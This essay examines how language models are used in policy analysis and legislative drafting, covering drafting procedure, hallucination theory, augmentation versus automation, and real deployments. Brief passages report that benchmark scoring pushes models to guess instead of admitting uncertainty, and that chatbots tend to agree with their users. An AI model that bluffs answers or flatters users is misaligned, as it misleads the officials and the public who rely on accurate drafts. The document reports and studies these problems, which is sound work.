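# People and language models in policy drafting and analysis: productivity, errors and human oversight

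## How laws and policy papers are written, and where language models enter

Language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Legislative staff, civil servants and analysts now use them for policy analysis and legislative drafting. Policy analysis gathers and weighs evidence, options and public views to advise decision-makers. Legislative drafting turns their decisions into legally precise text for a bill, an amendment or a regulation. People who do or study this work disagree about how much of it the models should do. Some want a model to assist a human author, others would give it whole tasks, and sceptics warn that quick drafts only shift the work to the specialists who have to check them. Much of the disagreement depends on what each step of the work requires.

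### From an idea to a statute

Suppose a government worries about tenants who drink from private wells, because some old wells contain lead. Officials first find out how many rented homes use wells, how often tests find lead, and what a test costs. They then write an options paper, which might compare a yearly test that landlords must pay for with a public subsidy and no legal duty to test. A minister picks the yearly test.

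According to the UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a department normally publishes a green paper to open the discussion, then a white paper with more detailed proposals, and holds one or more rounds of public consultation. When an idea starts in the US Congress, the staff of a member or committee do the groundwork. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, provides legal and policy analysis, and committee hearings serve some of the same purposes as public consultation in the UK.

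A British department then needs one Cabinet committee to agree the policy and another to give the bill a slot in the legislative programme. Meanwhile the department prepares drafting instructions, which explain the policy, set out the existing law and describe the changes needed. A departmental lawyer usually writes them, working from what the policy officials want. The instructions go to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose 50 or so drafters write all government bills. Two drafters usually work on each set of instructions, with one drafting and the other checking and commenting. They send the department a first draft with a letter of questions, and the exchange can run to many rounds.

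These drafters are legislative counsel, the specialist lawyers who draft or correct bills for a legislature or government. The UK Government also expects them to test the policy by looking for situations it fails to cover and ways around it. For example, a drafter might ask who tests a well that serves two rented houses with different owners. Jessica de Mounteney, who heads the London office, told Brecknell (2026) that when something is very difficult to draft, the policy behind it usually makes no sense.

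Each chamber of Congress has its own office of legislative counsel. Attorneys in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel consult the member or committee behind a proposal, sometimes at length, and must stay impartial about the policy, according to the office's *Career Opportunities* page. The office's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists the questions to settle: whom the policy covers, who will administer it, what happens to people who ignore it, when it starts and how it fits with existing law. Members don't have to use the office, but its attorneys worked on most House legislation, according to an office page archived in 2009. By October 2024, the office had 68 attorneys and faced growing demand, according to the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024). The attorneys also have software that shows how a bill would change existing law, or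 how an amendment would change a bill.

Other documents accompany the bill. In London, the bill team writes explanatory notes in consultation with departmental lawyers, and policy officials write an impact assessment. In Washington, committee reports and bill summaries serve a similar purpose. Legislators then amend the text. In the US House, counsel draft amendments for committee meetings and the floor, as well as compromise wording when the two chambers have passed different versions. In the House of Commons, a separate Public Bill Office helps individual members with their own bills and amendments, according to the House of Commons Commission's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). The detailed rules often come later, in regulations, which British departments and American agencies generally draft in-house.

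### Why legal text is unforgiving

Suppose the well-testing policy takes the form of an amendment to an existing Rented Homes Act (also invented). Section 2 defines "landlord" as a person who lets three or more homes. Section 4(1) requires landlords to keep the roof sound, section 4(2) requires them to give each tenant a rent book, and section 9 sets a fine for breaching section 4(1). The amendment adds section 4(3): "A landlord must test the water from any private well once a year." It also extends the section 9 fine to breaches of "section 4(2)", but the drafter meant section 4(3).

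The amendment reads smoothly but fails in two ways. The Act's definition excludes the owner of a single cottage with an old well, quite possibly the person the minister had in mind, so that owner has no duty to test. A landlord with ten cottages has the duty but faces no fine for ignoring it, and can now be fined for a missing rent book.

A court will not necessarily correct the mistake for the minister. In American law, as Killion (2022) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a definition binds wherever it applies, even when the word means something else in everyday use. Judges do sometimes correct a cross-reference if it points to a subdivision that does not exist or plainly cannot apply. In 2001 the US Supreme Court treated one as a leftover that Congress had forgotten to delete. But section 4(2) exists, and a legislature could sensibly want a fine over rent books. American courts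 generally presume that Congress "says what it means and means what it says" when the text is clear. A plausible mistake is therefore often more dangerous than an absurd one, because it may stand until the legislature passes another law.

Amendments are also easy to get wrong. Drafters describe the new wording that a bill adds to an old statute as "inside the quotes". The words "this Act" refer to the old statute when they appear inside the quotes, and to the bill when they appear outside. In 2018 the Supreme Court interpreted the words "this section" in amending language of this kind, and Killion notes that it found no basis for treating them as a drafting slip. Single words matter in definitions too, since a term that "means" A and B covers nothing else, while a term that "includes" A and B may also cover C.

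Human drafters also make such mistakes without software. The UK Government warns departments that a rushed timetable can produce errors that nobody spots until after enactment and that stop the policy from taking effect as intended.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. They then post-train it by rewarding helpful answers, which makes it follow instructions. The training text ends at a cutoff date and contains errors and outdated information, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out. If a statute was amended after the cutoff, the model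 will therefore give the old version unless someone supplies the new one.

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is invented, such as a citation to a source that does not exist. Bad training data explains only some of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining creates a pressure towards error even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof connects writing with judging. Anyone can turn a model into a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If that judge often errs, the model must also produce errors when it writes:

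error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the judge's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

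Language models can learn spelling and grammar because the same patterns recur throughout their training data. They also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear many times. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. In legislation, the standard wording of a commencement clause recurs often, while the number of the penalty subsection in a little-cited Act appears rarely and is hard to infer from a pattern. They did not test legislation, but if their reasoning carries over, a model's draft should be strongest in its phrasing and weakest in its references, and good phrasing makes a wrong reference harder to notice.

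Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that, so guessing always gives a better expected score. On a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered over three-quarters of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero under that rule, so each would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently did not make these models decline often enough, at least on questions chosen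 to be hard.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and then generates an answer from what it finds. In *Approaching the integration of large language models in the parliamentary workspace*, von Lucke (2025) recommends it where models are prone to hallucinate or give answers that miss the context. It lets the model draw on material newer than its training cutoff, provided someone keeps the collection current. It also supplies the model with one-off facts such as subsection numbers, and gives the human checker source documents to compare the draft with.

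A search can still return the wrong provision, or find the right one but miss a definition forty sections away that changes its meaning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, that their analysis of errors also covers models with search.

Current law is hard to represent in a database. The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject and incorporates later amendments, but Congress has enacted only some of its titles as law in their own right. To change the law in the other titles, a bill has to amend the underlying statute, whose section numbers usually differ. For example, the right to family leave is in section 2612 of title 29 of the Code, but a bill to change it must amend section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The original printed statute doesn't show later amendments, so the House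 Office of the Legislative Counsel maintains its own updated compilations. A model with access only to the Code could quote the law accurately and still draft an amendment to the wrong text. Databases also don't record whom a minister intended a law to cover, such as whether it should include the owner of a single cottage.

### The first AI-written measures

The first well-known experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now long out of date. That year the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI, with text that ChatGPT had generated. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Lieu called it the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. The article does not give the version of ChatGPT. A resolution of this sort expresses a view and does not become law, so a drafting error such as a misplaced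 cross-reference would have done no harm.

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a binding ordinance about the cost of replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had produced it with ChatGPT, but he told his colleagues this only after it had taken effect.

### Model use at each step in 2026

Policymakers now commonly use language models at the evidence and options stage. The Ministry of Justice (2026) told Parliament in April that AI helps its policy staff to brainstorm, clarify their drafting and search public information, and that it has given all staff tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. HM Treasury (2026) uses Copilot and an internal tool called HMT-GPT for policy work. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold, and that research led her to introduce a bill based on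 California's law. The public may also use models during consultation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who spoke to McQue, fears that machine-written comments will flood American agencies, which have to consider the comments they receive.

Practice varies more in the drafting of legal text. The Cabinet Office (2026) told Parliament in May that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the result. The Treasury does not use AI to draft legislation. Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, was still trialling AI in May, according to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026). De Mounteney told Brecknell in January that language models could not yet do the analysis needed to question a policy proposal, so complex drafting was beyond them. She named no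 model, and her judgement predates the models of late 2026. American regulators may be moving faster. McQue cites reports that the Trump administration plans to use Gemini to draft federal transportation regulations.

The British government has built a tool called Lex, which generates explanatory notes and searches legislation. Few departments had Lex in January. According to its documentation, users will probably need legal expertise to understand the search results. Priestley uses language models to summarise long bills in a few sentences for colleagues and constituents.

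She also uploads draft bills and asks for suggested revisions. In the House of Commons, the staff who help members write amendments have access to Copilot Chat, as all parliamentary account holders do. The House of Commons Commission keeps no record of whether or when they use it, so the number of amendments that began with a model is unknown.

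## The difference between augmentation and automation

In augmentation, a person still does or directs the substance of a task, as when a policy analyst asks a language model to look for gaps in an options paper she has written. In automation, the model does the task and a person at most approves the result, as when the analyst has the model write the paper, then glances at it and forwards it. Both words come from economics, where they have a slightly different meaning. Economists mostly want to know whether a technology raises or lowers the demand for workers, which can be a separate question from who shaped a particular text.

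### A job as a bundle of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital, meaning machines and software. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and automation moves some of them from the worker to the machine, while the rest can stay with the worker.

They place the tasks on a line of length one that runs from N − 1 to N, in order of people's advantage over machines. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. If machines are cheaper wherever they can do the work, and every task takes an equal share of spending, then:

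labour's share of income = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and machines do the lowest 30% of tasks, so labour receives 70% of income. If a new technology lets machines do another tenth of the tasks, I rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and labour's share falls to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Employment doesn't necessarily fall, because cheaper production can increase demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks that suit people better than machines raise N and labour's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, fewer new tasks for people and slower productivity growth.

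A tool that only makes someone faster at a task she still does herself doesn't change which tasks are automated. Economists who use the task model therefore need more categories than "automated" and "not automated". In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a forecasting exercise by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a nurse's job includes some tasks that AI leaves unchanged, some that it augments, some that it automates and some that it creates.

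### Replacing labour or adding to its output

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) define automation innovations as technologies that replace the labour going into an occupation, and augmentation innovations as those that improve the quality, variety or usefulness of what the occupation produces. To measure both, they compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with an official dictionary of the tasks workers perform in each occupation, and with the Census Bureau's list of specialised job titles, which they used as a guide to each occupation's output. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine counts as automation because it resembles the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it resembles the job title "Technician, fingernail".

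Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation patents and shrank in those exposed to automation patents. New job titles also appeared where there was more augmentation. Autor and colleagues tested whether the patents caused these changes by looking at patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. But one patent can count as both kinds, and occupations with many automation patents tend to have many augmentation patents too.

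Language models fit both definitions. If nobody in an office can read Danish, a model that lets an analyst brief her minister on Danish rules for private wells adds to what the office produces. If the model writes the summaries she used to write, it replaces her labour. The patent data end in 2018, which is too early to determine which effect of language models will be larger.

### The incentive to imitate people

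In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers could pass for a human's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that too much AI development still aims at this kind of imitation. He accepts that automation and augmentation both raise output per hour, but he is concerned about their effect on bargaining power. People who work with a machine to do things neither could do alone remain indispensable, while people whose abilities a machine can copy become dependent on whoever controls it. The trap is that those people no longer have the power to improve their position.

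Brynjolfsson thinks three groups have reasons to favour imitation anyway. Technologists know that a task is possible if people already do it. Managers can put a machine into an existing process and easily measure the saving, and labour is the largest cost at almost every company. Lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

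The tax argument mostly doesn't apply inside a government department, but the managerial one probably does. A department can count the hours a model saves on summaries far more easily than the bad policies a minister dropped because of better advice. Some people at AI companies are interested in changing the incentives. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards augmenting workers, though he didn't know whether it was possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

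Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, calls the distinction "conceptually vague". His example is the nineteenth-century knitting frame. Saying that the frame augmented its operator overlooks the workers whose livelihoods it destroyed. Brynjolfsson himself concedes in a note that the distinction is clear in theory but can be trickier in practice. The knitting frame is a good reason to distrust the word "augmentation" when a writer doesn't specify whose work is augmented. It is less of a reason to give up the distinction, since one can say whose work the machine augmented and whose it replaced.

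### How usage studies classify conversations

AI companies can study individual conversations, and Anthropic publishes its results in the Anthropic Economic Index series. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Claude to sort conversations into five types. The examples from policy work in this table are invented.

| Type | Group | What the user does | Example |
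|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little further exchange | Asks for a summary of a report on lead in well water |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports results back until the task is complete | Pastes in error messages from a broken spreadsheet formula |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the work together with Claude | Asks for an options paper, then for clearer costs |
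| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how another country regulates private wells |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on existing work | Asks whether a draft has missed an option |

Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 as augmentation and 43% as automation. Anthropic (2026) reports in the January edition of the Index that automation had overtaken augmentation by August 2025. By November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%, and the remaining conversations fitted none of the five types. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

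These figures come from Claude's consumer chat service. Automation is much more common when businesses connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API). It made up 77% of business uses in Anthropic's September 2025 report and about three-quarters in November. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports a sharp fall by February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified. In the November data, each API record held one request and one reply, with no link to earlier exchanges, so a long collaboration would have looked like a series of separate requests.

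None of these percentages is specific to policy work. In November 2025 only 46% of the chat conversations were for work of any kind, and the rest were personal or for coursework. According to the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months iterated more and delegated less than newer users, although Anthropic had earlier suggested that skilled users might automate more. Experience may not explain the difference, because early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

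Some ordinary requests are also hard to classify. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration with a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then for some concrete metrics. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition, illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The two users do much the same thing, but task iteration counts as augmentation and a feedback loop counts as automation.

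A larger problem is that chat logs don't show what people do afterward, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether users checked the facts, rewrote the answer or copied it unchanged. They point out that editing outside the chat would make the true share of augmentation higher than measured. But someone could also revise a draft with the model six times and then paste the result into a briefing without reading it, and the study would still count the conversation as augmentation.

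The number of exchanges also depends on the product. In the June edition, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat and office products took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, where Claude can work through long tasks by itself, the median session of this kind had one human prompt, although the requests were similar. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

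### One briefing in five steps

Suppose the minister with the well-testing policy wants a briefing on whether to extend it to holiday cottages. An analyst can write it alone or with a language model. The hours in this example are invented.

| Step | Hours without a model | Hours with a model | What the model does | Label for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the question with the minister's office | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Unchanged |
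| 2. Find the evidence | 4 | 2 | Suggests sources, from which the analyst chooses | Augmented |
| 3. Summarise the evidence | 3 | 0.5 | Writes a summary, which the analyst approves | Automated |
| 4. Weigh the options and recommend one | 3 | 3 | Raises objections to the analyst's draft | Augmented |
| 5. Check the briefing and get it cleared | 1 | 2 | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Total | 12 | 8.5 | | |

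Step 4 takes as long as before, but the analyst hopes for a better recommendation. Step 5 takes twice as long because she has to compare the summary with sources she hasn't read closely. Anthropic's method would probably count the request for a summary as automation and the conversations in steps 2 and 4 as augmentation. It would miss steps 1 and 5, which take three of the 8.5 hours.

When a language model completes one step in writing a briefing, it automates that step. In the task as a whole, it augments the analyst, who still chooses the sources and makes the recommendation. Handa and colleagues likewise note that automating simple tasks can enhance what people do when a person directs the wider work.

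Briefings are only part of the analyst's job. She also meets landlords' groups and answers the minister's questions, and the model changes little of that work. Brynjolfsson argues that AI may read mammograms better than radiologists do, but it can't do the 26 other tasks in their job description, such as comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. Models have improved greatly since then, so that count is out of date, but a job can still survive after several of its tasks are automated.

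The result may be different for the office as a whole. Suppose four analysts each spend 36 hours a week on briefings and together produce 12. With the model, 12 briefings take 102 hours, which is less than three analysts' time. If the minister wants no more than 12, the office can leave a post empty when someone retires. The model has then augmented three analysts and replaced a fourth. If the minister asks for 16 briefings, they take 136 hours and the office still needs all four analysts. Each analyst uses the model in the same way in both cases, so whether the office as a whole counts as augmented or partly automated depends on how many briefings the minister wants.

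Some companies seem to be leaving posts empty. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Surveys of users can easily miss this effect. For the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power, because the survey covered people who already use Claude regularly and wouldn't show that an office had decided not to hire an analyst.

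### Four tests that can disagree

A reader who wants to know what a model did to a document can ask who framed the question, who could have written the text without help, who can reject it and who is accountable for it.

The analyst and the minister's office framed the question for the briefing, which suggests augmentation, but a person can frame a question completely and still hand over all the work. In the January edition, Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated even though it leaves Claude few decisions. A person can also do the writing but leave important decisions to the model, which may matter more in policy work. If an analyst asks a model which options the minister should consider and then carefully writes up the four it suggests, the model has determined the range of options in the briefing.

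The economists' distinction is closer to asking who could have produced the text unaided. The analyst could have written the summary in step 3 herself, so the model replaced her labour. She can't read Danish, so a model's summary of a Danish study extends what she can do, and Brynjolfsson would call that augmentation. However, she can't check that summary against its source, as she can the first one. A model can therefore add most to her abilities where she is least able to reject its work. Volume can also make checking difficult, for instance when officials use a tool like the UK government's Consult to sort thousands of consultation responses.

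To reject a text, a person needs the time to read it, the skill to see what is wrong and the authority to send it back. Time may be the scarcest of these. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than a typical ministry, but an official who has no time to read the documents she approves can't really reject them. Some laws set their own tests of human involvement for such cases.

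A person nearly always answers for the text, because a model can't resign or explain itself to Parliament. The Cabinet Office's position is that a lead human drafter remains responsible, whether they wrote every word or none, so asking who is responsible can't separate augmentation from automation. A councillor in Porto Alegre used ChatGPT to write an ordinance. He chose its subject and answered for it politically, and his colleagues could have voted it down, so people were in charge in all three respects. But ChatGPT wrote the text, and the other councillors didn't know this when they voted.

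## The case for models as assistants to human authors

Most people who defend language models in policy work defend augmentation, in which a model searches, suggests, drafts and criticises while a person decides what the document says and answers for it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni draws the line between knowledge work, which is gathering, comparing and communicating knowledge, and legislative judgment, which rests on democratic authority. Comparing how ten states regulate private wells would count as knowledge work, while deciding that landlords should pay for well tests would be a legislative judgment.

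### What an assistant can add

Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that a model can help an author get from a blank page to "something on a page" faster. He compared this help to a spell checker's. He doesn't think models can supply the policy judgment that makes a law effective and fair, so the author still has to supply it.

A model can also widen the search for precedents. Monique Priestley used models to compare state data laws. When they turned up a promising one, she asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved in such efforts, and then introduced her bill. She says she always runs the results past another person. She worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that legislators are often looking for evidence for bills they already want to pass. Ryan Calo is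 concerned that because models learn from existing laws, they may steer drafters towards past practice when a departure from it would be better.

The strongest argument is probably about capacity. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff, and Priestley says the tools let her "be in more places at one time". South Dakota state senator Amber Hulse, who also has no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and legislation, according to the Washington Post's August 2026 investigation *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Calo points out that even in better-staffed offices, 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and AI might do better than some of them.

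Professional drafters are scarce too. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, calls AI a tool that needs "a skilled artisan". She thinks it can give a drafter a great starting point in the UK, where the statutes are online. Many Caribbean laws are not online, so a model must rely on news stories that mention them, and the drafter has far more left to do. AI may therefore help drafters least in some of the places that most need the help.

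### Limits that congressional staff set themselves

Both chambers of the US Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still had no permission in September to use tools more advanced than chatbots. House guidance lets AI help write legislation but not finalise it, and forbids staff to enter constituents' personal information into AI tools.

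Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, told The Washington Post that she asks Claude for the names and contact details of local reporters but writes to them herself. She doesn't use it for anything in her boss's name. She estimates that it saves her three or four hours a week. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take training, and her office runs unannounced spot checks. One Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions.

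These limits depend heavily on the individual office. Most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know their chamber's rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. This summer an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of a defence amendment with the words "Claude responded" still in the first line. He had broken no House rule, but evidently nobody had read that line before he submitted the summary. The Post spoke to just over two dozen lawmakers and staff, so its examples can't show how common each practice is. It also doesn't give the versions of the models they used.

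### New Zealand's explanatory notes

The New Zealand Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has about 100 staff and no software developers. It paid five companies a fixed $25,000 each to build five prototypes, as its deputy chief executive Andy Neale explains in the Ministry for Regulation's March 2026 panel *AI in action*. One company, Catalyst, tested whether a language model could write a usable first draft of an explanatory note.

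The office limited the prototype to amendment bills, for which a drafter has to compare every change with the Act it alters. According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, ordinary software breaks the documents into parts, using the structured files in which New Zealand already stores its legislation. The model writes only the summary of each clause. A drafter can then ask for another version, revise the summary or reject it.

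Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* describes a 2025 comparison of unnamed models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models did poorly with whole bills, and their summaries became far more accurate when they worked on one small piece at a time. Larger models generally wrote better summaries, but they cost more, their mistakes were harder to catch, and Catalyst worried that drafters would trust them too much. It therefore trained a small model further on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation and let drafters compare several versions of a summary. Newer models would probably write better drafts, but if the same pattern holds, their remaining mistakes will be even harder to notice.

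Nobody measured whether the prototype saved time, though Neale has suggested that halving the time needed to write a note would count as a success. By March the office was developing the prototype for regular use. Another of the five prototypes, which checked for plain language, showed that other drafting rules mattered more, and the office is now turning it into a quality review tool.

### Sorting and checking in other parliaments

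The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibusters, so that staff can compare proposals faster than by hand. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes GENAI4LEX-B, a project of the Italian Chamber of Deputies that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a set of tools called Ulysses, which analyse and classify legislative material. The Chamber is adding an internal chatbot and giving staff easier access to Claude, Gemini and GPT.

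De Vrieze, in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, argues that drafting tools can make legal language more consistent "without replacing human judgment". He works for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad. He also warns that many pilots remain isolated or depend on a few enthusiasts. Some of the Italian and Brazilian tools only classify text, which doesn't require a language model. Neither author gives error rates, which would matter because two amendments can look almost identical but differ by one word that changes who has to pay.

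In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a mistake finder, which flagged a legislative flaw that let online casinos avoid tax. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. Such a tool only needs to flag possible errors for a lawyer to confirm or dismiss, so a false alarm takes up some of the lawyer's time but doesn't put an error into the law.

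### The claim about a British act

In April 2026, reports circulated that the British government was using a language model to help write legislation. Their source was *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article by Dunn (2026). Dunn states that an act of Parliament already contains text written by a language model, and that the officials involved decided not to publicise this. He quotes one of them anonymously, but doesn't name the act or the model, or say how much of the text the model wrote.

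The official answers are more guarded. Later that month, technology minister Murray (2026), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, gave Parliament the assurance about a lead human drafter, and the Cabinet Office repeated it in May. Dearden (2026), in *Department for Business and Trade*, says the department uses AI for initial drafts, summaries and research, and that its policy requires human review. These answers are consistent with Dunn, because a lead drafter can be responsible for a sentence that a model wrote.

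### Which parts of policy work change

In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from early 2025, the London think tank Institute for Government expects models to change how officials gather evidence and turn it into proposals. It also expects them to change how ministers learn, because a minister can ask a model about a new subject instead of waiting for an official's briefing. Better-informed ministers might challenge their officials more usefully, but ministers might also become attached to superficial talking points.

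Other parts of the job change much less. An official still has to know which colleagues actually make a decision and how to get a policy past competing interests. Someone who wants hospitals to run more efficiently needs to know which parts of the system people are gaming and how doctors and nurses will react, and little of that is in writing. The Institute therefore thinks officials will increasingly add value through what they know that isn't on the internet. They would correct a model's drafts, check whether its recommendations fit the minister's values, and push it beyond standard answers. The paper predates the current models, but this argument may have dated less than its warnings about invented facts, because even a more capable model can't draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.

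Senior officials in Australia held similar views. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 federal, state and territory agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. The vast majority expected AI to augment public servants rather than replace them, partly because many laws require a specific, accountable officer to make a decision. They hoped to hand over dull, repetitive work and spend more time on complex problems and on the people they serve. Some already used Copilot for first drafts of policy briefs.

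Their fears included inaccurate or biased answers that nobody notices, dependence on a few foreign companies, and high costs. One official warned of "learned helplessness" among staff without the skills to question what a model gives them. Another thought a job without routine tasks could become more psychologically demanding. Several drew lessons from Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. One blamed most of its problems on people who had not taken their duties seriously, and worried that such people would not question AI output either.

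Hart and colleagues looked for officials who knew about AI in policy work and found some through professional networks, so the group may be more enthusiastic about AI than public servants generally. The interviews also record what officials expected, which is weaker evidence than measurements of their work.

### What the view depends on

A model is a good assistant to an author who can judge its draft, has time to do so, and would produce less or worse work without it. The drafters in New Zealand clearly meet the first condition, because they already write explanatory notes themselves. A legislator without staff may gain more capacity from a model but be less able to judge its output. Priestley says that language models make people think they have "a lawyer in their pocket". Policy staff have told her they fear that lobbyists will give committees AI-written amendments that legislative counsel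 has not reviewed, although she knows of no case of this. Calo is less worried, because senior staff and then members vet early drafts. That reasoning applies better to Congress than to a state senator who works alone.

If a model saves an analyst three hours of writing but she needs three hours to check the result, she gains nothing unless the document is better. An office can also use the time it saves to produce more documents, each of which someone has to read. A Republican press secretary with strict limits on AI told the Post that her office "could churn out so many op-eds" if the limits were looser.

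The last condition depends on what would have happened without the model. Wilson, who trains congressional staff at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, makes this point about the Congressional Research Service in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Wilson thinks the House needs to emphasise that AI "augments, not replaces". The research service has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has a backlog of thousands of bills. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress said that even a single hallucination would be unacceptable. Wilson replies that no AI system can meet that standard, and that insisting on it leaves expensive tools unused. An imperfect summary may well be an improvement if a bill would otherwise have none, provided readers know how far to trust it, but it is worse than a good summary that an analyst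 would otherwise have written.

### Whether writing is a form of thinking

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Dunn, "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." She wants people to choose the words of a statute with the utmost care, because a court case decades from now might depend on one of them. Her objection would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, because people who don't write the text themselves may understand it less well.

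Suppose an analyst is writing that landlords must test their wells, and gets stuck because she doesn't know who should test a well that two landlords share. By getting stuck, she learns that the policy has a gap. Jessica de Mounteney makes a similar point when she remarks that policies which are very hard to draft usually make no sense. A model could finish the sentence smoothly, and the analyst might never notice the gap.

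A model can make an author think harder, and this answers Bender better than the argument that it saves time. Simon Case, who used to head the British civil service, made that argument when he asked Dunn why anyone would resist a technology that could "save vast amounts of time", but the time saved may be time people used to spend thinking. In *Loophole* (2025), CALC's journal for legislative drafters, Roy Lee rates several models on how well they identify the policy questions to settle before drafting begins. A model that raised shared wells with the analyst would restore the warning. The Institute for Government similarly suggests that officials ask a model for feedback on their own ideas.

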